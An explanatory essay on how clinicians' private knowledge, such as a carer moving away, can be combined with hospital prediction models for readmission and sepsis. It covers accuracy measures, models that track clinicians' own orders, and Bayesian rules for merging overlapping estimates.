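# Combining Clinicians' Private Information with Algorithmic Predictions

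## What a clinician can know that a prediction model cannot

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns recorded data about a patient into an estimate of risk. It can be a points score that a nurse adds up on paper or a neural network in the hospital's record system. Clinicians make the same kind of estimate in their heads, using the record and whatever else they have noticed. Psychologists began comparing the two systematically in the 1950s, and in most comparisons the rules have predicted better on average, partly because they apply the same weights every time. A clinician can still have relevant information about a particular patient that the rule doesn't use, but it is difficult to use that information without losing the rule's consistency.

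In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 78-year-old woman is going home after five days in hospital with heart failure. Using her age, laboratory values, earlier admissions and other entries in her record, the hospital's model estimates a 14% risk that she will be readmitted within 30 days. The ward physician has the same record, but he also knows that her daughter, who sorts her pills every Sunday and notices when her ankles swell, is moving to another city on Friday. He estimates the risk at 30%.

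### Predicting who comes back

Up to one in five adults discharged from American hospitals have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. *Man vs. Machine* (Nguyen, Washington and colleagues, 2021) puts the annual cost to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, at $26 billion. Since 2012 Medicare has fined hospitals for excessive readmissions after certain conditions, including, according to Nguyen and colleagues, heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia and chronic lung disease. Hospitals responded with programmes to keep discharged patients well at home. These programmes take a lot of staff time and have helped only modestly when given to every inpatient, so hospitals want to identify the patients most likely to return before discharging them. Staff can then arrange an early clinic appointment or a home care referral for a patient with a high risk score.

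Analysts build a readmission model from a large set of past discharges, fitting weights that turn the information in a patient's record into a probability that she will return to hospital. The LACE index uses only four items: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) and recent emergency department visits. The model that Nguyen and colleagues tested at a public hospital in Dallas uses 24, including age, type of insurance, vital signs, complications in hospital and where the patient goes on discharge. It does not include whether the patient has a daughter who can help her at home.

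### What counts as private information

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong ran online experiments in which people forecast demand for products. They use "private information" to mean information that a person has, that an algorithm has no access to, and that can improve the prediction. The information can be subtle or banal, and it counts even if a better record system would have captured it. For hospitals, it helps to widen "has no access to" to "does not use", because a fact can be in the record without being used in the model's calculation.

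The requirement that the fact improve the prediction excludes more than one might expect. In *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models*, adding data on patients' social circumstances did not meaningfully improve predictions of avoidable readmission or death in a general patient population. One explanation given in the paper is that poverty and isolation are correlated with illnesses already in the model, so the score already reflected much of their effect. The added data did improve predictions for some groups, including patients aged 65 and over.

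*Examining the association of social risk with heart failure readmission*, a study of patients in the American veterans' health system, suggests that knowing about the daughter might improve on the model's prediction. After adjustment for age and the clinical predictors in Medicare's own model, patients who lacked social support had 4.65 times the odds of readmission. Patients who lived alone had about the same odds as everyone else, so a checkbox for living alone would not have captured this risk. Applied to the woman with heart failure, the odds ratio for lacking social support would raise her risk from 14% to about 43%. But its confidence interval runs from 1.31 to 17.38, which puts her risk anywhere between 18% and 74%. The same analysis also associates precarious housing with lower odds of readmission, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on it. The physician's estimate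 of 30% is defensible, but an estimate of 20% would be too.

Much of clinicians' private information never enters the record, such as how the patient looks, how steadily she walks to the bathroom, and what she said when the nurse asked about salt. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) gives a patient's physical presentation as an example of information that doctors take in easily but that is hard to codify. Records can also lack plain facts. In one American hospital system, they lacked the living situation of 55% of patients, according to *Diagnosis-specific readmission risk prediction using electronic health data* (2014).

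Some facts are in the record, but in a form the model cannot use. If a social worker had typed "daughter relocating" into a free-text note, a model that accepts only coded variables would still have returned 14%.

Clinicians can also know about events that happen after a model computes its score. Most of the 21 predictors in the model of *Predictive modeling for 14-day unplanned hospital readmission risk* are available early in the stay, which gives staff days to prepare. But a score computed on the second day cannot reflect a fall on the last night or a later phone call from the patient's daughter. The Dallas model partly solves this by including length of stay and discharge destination, but its score cannot be final until the patient is about to leave.

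Clinicians also learn from experience with this patient or this ward. The physician may remember from two earlier admissions that the patient stops taking her diuretic, the drug that clears excess fluid, whenever she travels. The charge nurse may know that the local home care agency has no free places until the middle of the month. The line between information and opinion is blurry here. A remembered fact about the patient is information, but a general sense, built up over twenty years, that patients like her do badly is closer to an opinion about how much weight to give her recorded facts. A model fitted to thousands of discharges usually has more cases to set that weight from.

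No single person has all of this information. Nguyen and colleagues surveyed physicians and two advanced practice providers, and they list the absence of nurses, pharmacists, social workers and case managers as a limitation of their study.

### Other reasons to disagree with a model

Suppose the daughter were staying. The physician might still say 30%, and for reasons that have nothing to do with private information.

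A clinician may weigh the same facts differently from the model, giving more importance to a patient's failing kidneys. He could be right, but anyone could test his weighting against past records without asking him.

The clinician may also have a goal other than predicting readmission. Perhaps he calls a patient high-risk because that label is the only way to get her a nurse's visit, or because he worries that she will die at home, which a readmission model does not predict. Rastogi and colleagues treat such differences as differences in how the task is defined, separate from differences in the information available. Sometimes the model has the wrong target. Rastogi and colleagues cite a well-known hospital tool that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need for care, and so contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones.

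Bias can push the estimate either way. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that doctors are too optimistic about how well their care works and about their own patients' ability to stay out of hospital. Expectation can also make people see patterns that aren't there. Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* (2005), describe experiments from the 1960s in which the psychologists Chapman and Chapman paired patients' drawings with diagnoses at random and showed the pairs to students. The students reported virtually the same links between drawings and diagnoses that practising clinicians claimed to find in real patients.

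Noise may also explain some of the gap between the physician's estimate and the model's. The physician might give a different estimate, such as 22%, if shown the same chart on another day. Meehl, the psychologist who did most to start the comparison of clinicians with formulas, likened unaided judgment to a shopper estimating by eye that a full trolley comes to about $17.

In all these cases, an observer sees only that the physician's number differs from the model's, and the physician may not be able to tell the cases apart either. Nguyen and colleagues expected doctors to beat their model because doctors know more about patients' social circumstances. But in the 296 discharges where the clinician named a social, psychiatric or substance problem as the most likely reason for a return, the model ranked the patients slightly better than the clinician did. The questionnaire did not ask for the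 clinicians' reasoning, so they may have had no useful social facts, or they may have had them and misjudged how much they mattered.

### The broken leg

The standard example of a fact that should override a formula's prediction comes from Meehl. A formula predicts very successfully whether a certain man will go to the cinema in a given week. Then somebody learns that he is in a cast with a fractured femur. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so anyone who has seen the cast should ignore the prediction.

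The broken-leg example is part of an older dispute. Meehl's book on clinical and statistical prediction quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it a fallacy to reason that because 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, *this* delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl used the broken leg to concede only that a particular fact can justify overriding the formula when it makes the outcome nearly certain and is too rare for the formula to have included it. Designers could in theory add a variable for each such event, but they could never list them all.

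The departing daughter is a weaker case than the broken femur. Her leaving does not settle the outcome, as the range from 18% to 74% shows. It is also not especially rare for patients to lose the person who looks after them, and a hospital could add the question "who manages the medicines?" to its discharge form. More generally, Bishop and Trout expect that when an expert beats the best available rule by using an extra cue, somebody can usually build a new rule that includes the cue and does at least as well as the expert. That seems right for common facts but much less so for a rare one like a broken femur.

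Bishop and Trout's main warning is that people see broken legs, the exceptions that justify overriding a rule, more often than they occur. In the studies they review, experimenters gave people a statistical rule and let them depart from it when they saw fit, sometimes after telling them that the rule alone was more accurate than experts. People ended up less accurate than if they had simply followed the rule, and expertise usually made no difference. The evidence is old (the three works Bishop and Trout cite for this date from 1966 to 1984), and how far it applies at the bedside depends on how often the participants knew a fact that the rule lacked. Still, if a rule is more reliable than a person, it will be right more often across all the cases where they disagree. The person can nevertheless be right in some recognisable subset of those cases. Bishop and Trout allow for one, in which the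 expert has a well-supported theory and relies on a cue outside the rule. A physician who knows that a patient has missed diuretic doses can claim this exception, since doctors understand well how missed doses lead to fluid on the lungs. But he can't tell from the mechanism how much the risk changes.

The clinician also learns little from practice about whether his exceptions are good ones. If he arranges a nurse's visit and the woman stays well, he cannot know whether she would have stayed well without it. If she gets worse, she may go elsewhere, and he may not hear of it. *Diagnosis-specific readmission risk prediction using electronic health data* estimates that about one readmission in five is to a different hospital.

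### How to read a model's accuracy

Ten invented patients are enough to show the usual measures. Patient G is the woman with heart failure.

| Patient | Model's risk | Back within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | yes |
| B | 35% | no |
| C | 28% | no |
| D | 22% | no |
| E | 18% | no |
| F | 16% | no |
| G | 14% | yes |
| H | 10% | no |
| I | 8% | no |
| J | 4% | no |

The C-statistic (also called AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Two patients came back and eight did not, which makes 16 pairs. Patient A ranks above all eight, and patient G ranks above only H, I and J, so 11 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly and the C-statistic is 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

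*Postdischarge Environment Following Heart Failure Hospitalization* (2013) reported that readmission models for heart failure rarely exceeded a c-statistic of 0.70, clearly below what models achieve for death after discharge. It also suggested that a fairly high proportion of readmissions may be chance events. If so, clinicians could not close all of the gap between 0.70 and 1 either.

Calibration is the agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks add up to 200%, or two expected readmissions, and two occurred, so the model is calibrated overall. A proper check would need many more patients, to see whether about one in ten of those with scores near 10% were readmitted. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If every risk in the table were halved, the C-statistic would stay at 0.69, but the model would predict one readmission instead of two.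 If every patient were given a risk of 20%, the total would be exactly right, but the C-statistic would fall to 0.5.

A hospital needs a cutoff to decide who gets the nurse's visit. Sensitivity is the share of returning patients who fall above the cutoff, and specificity is the share of the others who fall below it. With a cutoff of 20%, the model flags A, B, C and D. It catches one of the two patients who returned (sensitivity 50%) and leaves out five of the eight who did not (specificity 62.5%). With a cutoff of 12%, sensitivity rises to 100%, but specificity drops to 37.5% and the hospital pays for seven visits. A clinician who rarely calls anyone high-risk will have low sensitivity and high specificity however well he ranks patients, so neither figure means much without the other.

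Replacing the model's 14% for G with the physician's 30% moves her above every non-returning patient except B and raises the C-statistic from 0.69 to 0.94. With the cutoff at 20%, it also doubles sensitivity without changing specificity. One fact makes this much difference only because the table has just ten patients. If the physician had instead raised C from 28% to 50% on a hunch, the C-statistic would have fallen to 0.63.

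### Complementarity

In the literature on people working with algorithms, complementarity means that the two together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property, which holds when the team's loss, or error, is smaller than both the human's and the model's on the same cases.

The standard requires the physician and the model together to outperform each of them alone. If the physician alone misjudges 30 patients in 100, the model alone 25, and the physician with the model 27, the model has helped the physician, but the hospital would have done better using the model alone. The result can also depend on the measure, since the two together may rank patients better than either alone but be worse calibrated.

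*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), following earlier work by Hemmer and colleagues, describes two sources of complementarity. One is a difference in information, as in the example of the daughter. The other is a difference in capability, as when one party makes better use of evidence that both have.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that, on average, teams of people and AI systems perform worse than the better of the two working alone. Such results call for caution because, as Rastogi and colleagues point out, many experiments have given untrained online workers tasks that call for an expert, or have given the person exactly the data the model had, which rules out private information by design. In healthcare, studies in real settings do sometimes find that the team does better, but they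 often leave the reason unexplained. The gain might come from facts only the clinician knows, such as the daughter's move, or from averaging two imperfect readings of the same chart.

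## What medical records leave out and what they reveal

Hospitals attach diagnosis codes to every stay, largely for billing. Codes exist for social problems such as homelessness, but they give an incomplete picture. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) write in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* that social circumstances are often under-documented in the structured parts of the record and appear more often in free-text notes.

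Researchers who want the facts in the notes have to search for them. In *Social contributions as risk factors for readmissions after lung transplantation*, reviewers read patients' charts to find readmissions with social causes, because no variable for a non-medical readmission existed. According to the paper, billing codes probably do not capture these cases, and chart review probably undercounts them, since reviewers can find only what a patient disclosed and a staff member wrote down.

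*Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors* used a language-processing program called Moonstone to search 93,670 notes on about 6,200 heart attack patients. It found 46,123 mentions of social risk factors, most often practical help from other people and difficulty with everyday tasks. The notes recorded practical help for 51% of the patients who came back within 30 days, but only 32% of those who did not. This looks like the reverse of the veterans' heart failure study, in which patients who lacked support had much higher odds of returning. A likely explanation is that staff write about a patient's helpers when she needs help. If so, a model trained on such notes might give the woman with heart failure a higher risk because a nurse wrote "daughter sorts pills", and a lower risk once the notes no longer mentioned her daughter.

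### Why social facts add little to a model's accuracy

*Using social risks to predict unplanned hospital readmission and emergency care* covers 156,690 admissions of American veterans and groups diagnosis codes, screening answers and assessments into nine kinds of social risk. After adjustment for age, sex and a medical readmission score, veterans with no recorded social risk had a 5.2% probability of an unplanned return within 30 days, compared with 9.1% for those who could not reliably get enough food.

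Even a difference that large barely improves a model's ranking of patients. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are short of food and the rest have no social risk. About 46 of the 500 would return, and about 494 of the other 9,500. Then 8.4% of the patients who return would be short of food, compared with 4.8% of those who don't, and a model that used only this fact would have a C-statistic of 0.52. Each of the 500 has nearly twice the risk of the other patients, but the fact doesn't help the model rank the other 9,500 against each other. This probably helps to explain why adding social data didn't meaningfully improve predictions for a general patient population. An unchanged C-statistic is therefore poor evidence that a social fact doesn't matter for the patients it applies to.

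Hospitals can also ask patients about social risks directly. *Impact of Social Risk Screening on Discharge Care Processes and Postdischarge Outcomes* followed a hospital programme that did so during the COVID-19 pandemic. The readmission rate was 27% before screening began and 17% afterwards. But after adjustment for trends over time and differences between patients, screening had no clear association with readmission (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.46). That interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit or some harm. Screening also only records a risk, and someone still has to arrange help for a patient who, for example, can no longer rely on her daughter.

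### The timing of test orders

Records also contain information that nobody meant to put there. For example, sicker patients have longer records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated healthy, and almost seven times as many days with medication orders.

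Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. They used the records of all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated over one year. For each test, they fitted one model to the result, one to when the test was ordered (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind) and one to both. All three models included the patient's age, sex and race.

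In one study of white blood cell counts, which often rise with infection, 85.4% of patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am were alive three years later. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when the count was abnormal (93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones). Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill. Repeat tests showed a similar pattern. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and 95.3% for those with an abnormally high count after a gap of at least a year.

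For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having an order in the record was significantly associated with survival. The association was usually with lower survival, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol and others that doctors order at routine check-ups, it was with higher survival. In the models that used two consecutive tests, either the result or the circumstances of the order improved on age, sex and race for 174 tests, and the circumstances predicted better than the result for 118 of them. When Agniel and colleagues repeated the analysis for readmission within 30 days, the circumstances predicted better than the result for 56 of 70 tests, and the hour of the day was most often the best single predictor.

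For most tests, the result and the timing of the order together predicted survival best. Not all of the timing effect reflects clinicians' suspicion. Early-morning tests are far more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients, which explained some of the association between hour and survival. Levels of some substances in the blood also vary naturally over the day. The models were deliberately simple, with one kind of test in each, so the hour of an order might add less to a model that already had the patient's diagnoses and drugs. The data are also about twenty years old.

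Nurses' charting contains similar traces. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. CONCERN, a hospital warning system, is built on nurses' charting patterns.

### Models trained on clinicians' actions

If orders reflect suspicion, a model should predict outcomes reasonably well without any measurements of the patient. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested this with billing data from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The data list each item a hospital charged for but include no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. For a heart attack patient, the first day's list might include a heart tracing, two tests for troponin (a marker of heart muscle damage), aspirin and a bed with heart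 monitoring. The list shows that a doctor ordered the troponin tests but not their results.

The researchers built three kinds of model. The first used only demographics, such as age, marital status and type of insurance. The second added information available when the patient arrived, including the type of admission and the admitting physician's specialty. The third added every charge up to midnight on the first day, which a neural network processed as a sequence. They compared this third model with published results from two hospitals for models that used the full record of the first 24 hours, including notes and test results. The figures are C-statistics.

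| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record (published) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Measured as improvement over 0.5, the score for guessing, the models trained on charges achieved 87% of the full-record models' performance for death, 78% for readmission and 89% for long stays. The two sets of models were tested on different patients, so these comparisons are only rough. The charge models were at a disadvantage because they had only half an hour of data on a patient who arrived at 11.30 pm, for example, and because the researchers did not tune them to individual hospitals. But they had roughly 200 times as many stays to train on.

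Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues interpret the similar performance as a sign that full-record models may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", using doctors' actions as a stand-in for their suspicions. The comparison can't quite establish that, because two models can reach similar accuracy from different evidence. A full-record model might use a low blood pressure reading where the charge model uses the drug a doctor gave to raise it. The charge lists also mix deliberate orders with routine ones, and the researchers could not say which charges came from a doctor's judgment. Their simpler models, which used no charges, already captured most of the performance of the published ones with information such as age and type of insurance, which doesn't reflect a doctor's suspicions.

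The study gives a useful benchmark. If a model with the full record scores only 0.71 for readmission, its developers have not shown that the measurements in the record add anything to what clinicians' actions reveal. Most models for heart failure readmission would fail this test because they rarely exceed 0.70, although patients who all have the same disease are harder to rank than a hospital's whole population.

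Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also trained a model on heart attack patients alone, and it predicted those patients' outcomes better than the model trained on all patients. They suggest that the same order means different things in different illnesses. A troponin test, for example, is routine for a patient with chest pain but more informative for a patient who came in with a broken hip. That context comes from the diagnosis, which a doctor has to make first.

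### When a model agrees with the clinician

Suppose the ward physician, worried about the daughter's move, asks for a social work consultation and an extra set of blood tests. The hospital has a newer model that counts orders, and its estimate for the woman rises from 14% to 22%. The physician takes this as support for his own estimate of 30%. But only his orders changed the model's inputs, so the higher score mostly reflects his own worry. A second opinion is useful because it could have differed from his. The more evidence two estimates share, the less their agreement should add to his confidence, and the size of that reduction can be calculated.

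Such a score can also mislead a clinician who has changed his mind. In an example from Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, a doctor orders a test because he suspects a condition with a poor prognosis. The test comes back normal and he drops the idea, but the order stays in the record and keeps the patient's score high. When the doctor sees the score, he may start looking for a danger he has already ruled out. If clinicians come to rely on the score and wait for it before ordering tests, the model would also lose some of the information that made it accurate.

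When two risk estimates come from different evidence, their disagreement can be more useful than their agreement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a patient who has a scan for a clot in the lung. Her doctor acts as though the scan were clear, so a model fitted to doctors' orders gives her a low risk, but a model that reads the scan gives her a high one. Either the doctor or the scan-reading model has made a mistake, so someone should look at the scan again.

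Some developers now check how much their models depend on testing patterns. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists clinical suspicion among the sources of bias in its laboratory data and includes control analyses that measure how much the choice and timing of doctors' test orders contribute to its predictions.

### Sepsis models before and after clinicians act

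Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run models that raise an alert when a patient's risk climbs. An alert helps little if the doctor has already started antibiotics. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to many American hospitals, released a widely used sepsis model whose inputs included antibiotics.

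Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They scored it three times on successively earlier parts of each stay. In the strictest test, they discarded every prediction made after a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for signs of sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

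| Predictions counted | C-statistic | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model did no better than guessing. Part of the fall is unrelated to clinicians' suspicion, because there is less data of any kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so reliance on orders probably explains some of the Epic model's decline, but not most of it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covered two county emergency departments in 2023, reported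 a median warning time of 0 minutes.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own patients, and it performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version's C-statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. On the same patients, the original version's C-statistic ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 before they met the criteria. The new model's alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as recognition by a clinician.

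Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system, the new version had a C-statistic of 0.89 under the most common research definition, Sepsis-3. The C-statistic did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic or culture order, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly. However, a second measure, which is higher when fewer of the flagged patients are false alarms, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the same lactate restriction. The restriction therefore probably changed which patients were in the comparison, which may explain part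 of the drop to 0.75.

The new version was also tested on an easier task in these studies than the old one was in Michigan. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the C-statistic was 0.75.

A further difficulty is that the definition of sepsis can depend on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so untreated sepsis does not count as a case. A model that predicts this label well is partly predicting whether a doctor will suspect an infection. Discarding the predictions made after the first order removes the doctor's suspicion from the model's inputs but not from the outcome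 it predicts.

The label may also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Sepsis is probably easier to spot in a prepared case description than on a busy ward. Even so, a warning a few hours before the formal onset may come when the doctor at the bedside already suspects sepsis.

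### Software that reads notes and transcribes consultations

A language model can turn a phrase in a social worker's note, such as "daughter relocating," into a variable for a prediction model. Given the patient's notes and a question, such as whether she has help with her medicines, the language model returns an answer in a fixed format, which the prediction model treats like any other variable. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, used language models to find social facts in health records, and Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025), in *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, did so in France. Wang and colleagues compared language models with hand-written search rules, taking cost into account. This work is about extracting the facts, not about whether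 a readmission model predicts better with them. The food shortage example suggests that average gains in prediction could be small even if the extraction were perfect.

Notes are also harder to interpret than coded fields. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Annotate Complex Cases*, point out that a patient's housing status can be ambiguous and can change between notes or even within one. Information about the daughter could be just as unclear. Monday's note might record that she manages the medicines and Thursday's that she is moving, while the discharge summary repeats Monday's version because somebody copied it forward. A program that reads all three has to work out which is current.

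Clinical notes contain opinions as well as facts. Dutta and colleagues suggest that sepsis models could improve by using language models to extract, among other things, a clinician's suspicion of infection from the notes. That would probably make the models more accurate, but it would also increase their overlap with the clinician's own estimate. If a physician writes that he expects a patient back within the week, and that sentence raises her score, he shouldn't treat the score as independent support for his opinion.

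Transcription software captures information that would otherwise never get into a note. It records the conversation between clinician and patient, converts the speech to text and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. The daughter's move might come up while the physician listens to the woman's chest, and he might never have typed it himself. But if the hospital keeps only the signed note, the move stays on record only if the software includes it in the draft and the physician leaves it in.

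A recording of the consultation also misses what happens elsewhere, such as a daughter's phone call to the ward or a remark to the night nurse. It leaves out what the physician sees but doesn't mention, such as how long a patient takes to get out of her chair. Patients may leave things out when a relative is in the room.

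## How two partly overlapping estimates should be combined

Suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients return within 30 days, and that a physician and a model each estimate a 40% risk for one patient. If both estimates come from the same evidence, the best combined estimate is 40%. If they come from entirely separate evidence, it is 64%. A simple average gives 40% either way. The right answer depends on the overlap, the part of the evidence that the two estimates share, which can't be determined from the two numbers alone.

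### The rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and a risk of 40% means odds of 0.67. To update the odds on new evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among patients who return than among those who don't. If evidence raises an estimate from the base rate of 20% to 40%, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.67, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2.67.

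If the physician's evidence and the model's are independent given the outcome, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independence given the outcome means that, among patients who will return, those with the physician's warning sign are no more likely than the others to have the model's, and that the same is true among patients who won't return. The odds are then 0.25 × 2.67 × 2.67 = 1.78, which is a probability of 64%. The same calculation works directly on the two estimates:

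combined odds = physician's odds × model's odds ÷ base-rate odds

Both estimates already include the base rate, so the division stops it from counting twice.

The rule can be checked by counting patients. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000, the physician's warning sign and the model's each appear in 64% of those who return and 24% of those who don't.

| Patients | Returned | Did not return | Share who returned |
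|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| With the physician's sign | 128 | 192 | 40% |
| With the model's sign | 128 | 192 | 40% |
| With both, if the signs are independent given the outcome | 82 | 46 | 64% |
| With both, if they are the same sign | 128 | 192 | 40% |

Most real pairs of estimates share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose a patient's starting chance of returning is 20%, or odds of 0.25. The physician and the model both use her failing kidneys, which multiply those odds by about 1.63, and each also has one separate piece of evidence that multiplies them by the same amount. Each alone therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.67 and arrives at 40%. Counting each of the three pieces of evidence once gives odds of 1.09, or 52%. The rule for independent evidence would count the kidneys twice and give 64%.

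The rule also works for low risks. If the physician and the model each estimate 10% from independent evidence, the combined estimate is about 5%. For both high and low risks, though, the rule assumes that each estimate is calibrated. If only 30% of the patients whom the physician puts at 40% come back, his estimates need correcting before they are combined with the model's.

A hospital can learn about the overlap from its own records if they include each patient's outcome and separate estimates from the physician and the model. It could check what share of the past patients whom both put at about 40% returned. A share near 40% would mean the evidence is mostly shared, and a share near 64% would mean it is mostly separate.

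### Why the best estimate can lie outside the range

A combined estimate of 64% may seem odd when the physician and the model each put the risk at 40%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) shows how this can happen with an example about coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should now put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3, but the best combined estimate depends on whether they watched the same flip. If they did, it is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the best estimate is 4/5.

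The effect can be much larger for a rare disease. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Considered alone, a flag from either one means the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their evidence is independent, a flag from both raises the chance to 83.1%, so together they could justify treatment even if neither could alone.

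The same thing can happen when the two estimates differ, as they do for the woman with heart failure. The model gives her 14%, and the physician, who knows that her daughter is moving away, estimates 30%. Suppose he would have said 10% from the chart alone. The daughter's move has then multiplied his odds by 3.9. If the model predicts better from the chart than he does, and he is right about the daughter, the best estimate comes from multiplying the model's odds by 3.9. That gives 39%, which is higher than both estimates. But if he would have said 25% from the chart alone, the move has multiplied his odds by only 1.3, and the same calculation gives 17%. The best estimate therefore depends on how much of his 30% comes from the daughter's move and how much from his own reading of a chart that the model has already used.

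### How a less accurate person can improve a better model

A clinician who is less accurate than a model can still improve its forecasts. Suppose that a model's forecasts of how long patients will stay in hospital are typically off by two days and a nurse's by three, and that neither's forecasts are too high or too low on average. If their errors are unrelated, the nurse's forecast will often be too long when the model's is too short, and the errors partly cancel. Averaging the two forecasts cuts the typical error to 1.8 days. Giving the model 69% of the weight, which reflects its greater accuracy, cuts it to 1.7.

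Combining the two estimates helps less as their errors become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the simple average is typically off by 2.2 days, which is worse than the model alone. The best weighted average then gives the nurse only 14% of the weight and barely improves on the model. At a correlation of two-thirds, the best weight for the nurse is zero. So a hospital whose model is more accurate than its nurses still needs to know whether the two make similar errors on the same patients before deciding whether to stop asking the nurses.

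Ibrahim, Kim and Tong write in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* that human forecasts can improve an algorithm's performance when used as one of its inputs, even if the forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's own predictions.

Amin and colleagues define the value of a source of information as the most it could reduce a decision-maker's expected error. The marginal value of a model to a physician is the value of the model and the physician's own information together, minus the value of the physician's information alone. This can be much smaller than the model's value on its own. A model that reads the same X-ray as a specialist may be very useful to a junior doctor and almost useless to the specialist. The marginal value can also be larger, as in the rare disease example, where each source is worth little without the other. A new version of a model can therefore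 do better on a benchmark without helping its users, if the improvement is in something they already do well.

### Averaging

The simplest way to combine two estimates is to average them. Blattberg and Hoch recommended this to businesses in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), under the formula "50% model + 50% manager". In each of five business forecasting situations, a combination of a simple statistical model and a manager's judgment predicted better than either one alone. On average, R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, was 0.09 higher than for the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. This is a considerable gain for such a crude method, but the managers probably knew things that the simple models left out. A ward physician may have less to add to a model that already uses the physician's test orders.

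Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental versus statistical prediction*, proposed that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information is available and whether both have it. If so, a study that gives a clinician and a formula the same file doesn't show how they would compare on a ward where the clinician has also met the patient. Yaniv and Hogarth also concluded that combining human judgment with a model can improve prediction, since the two have different strengths.

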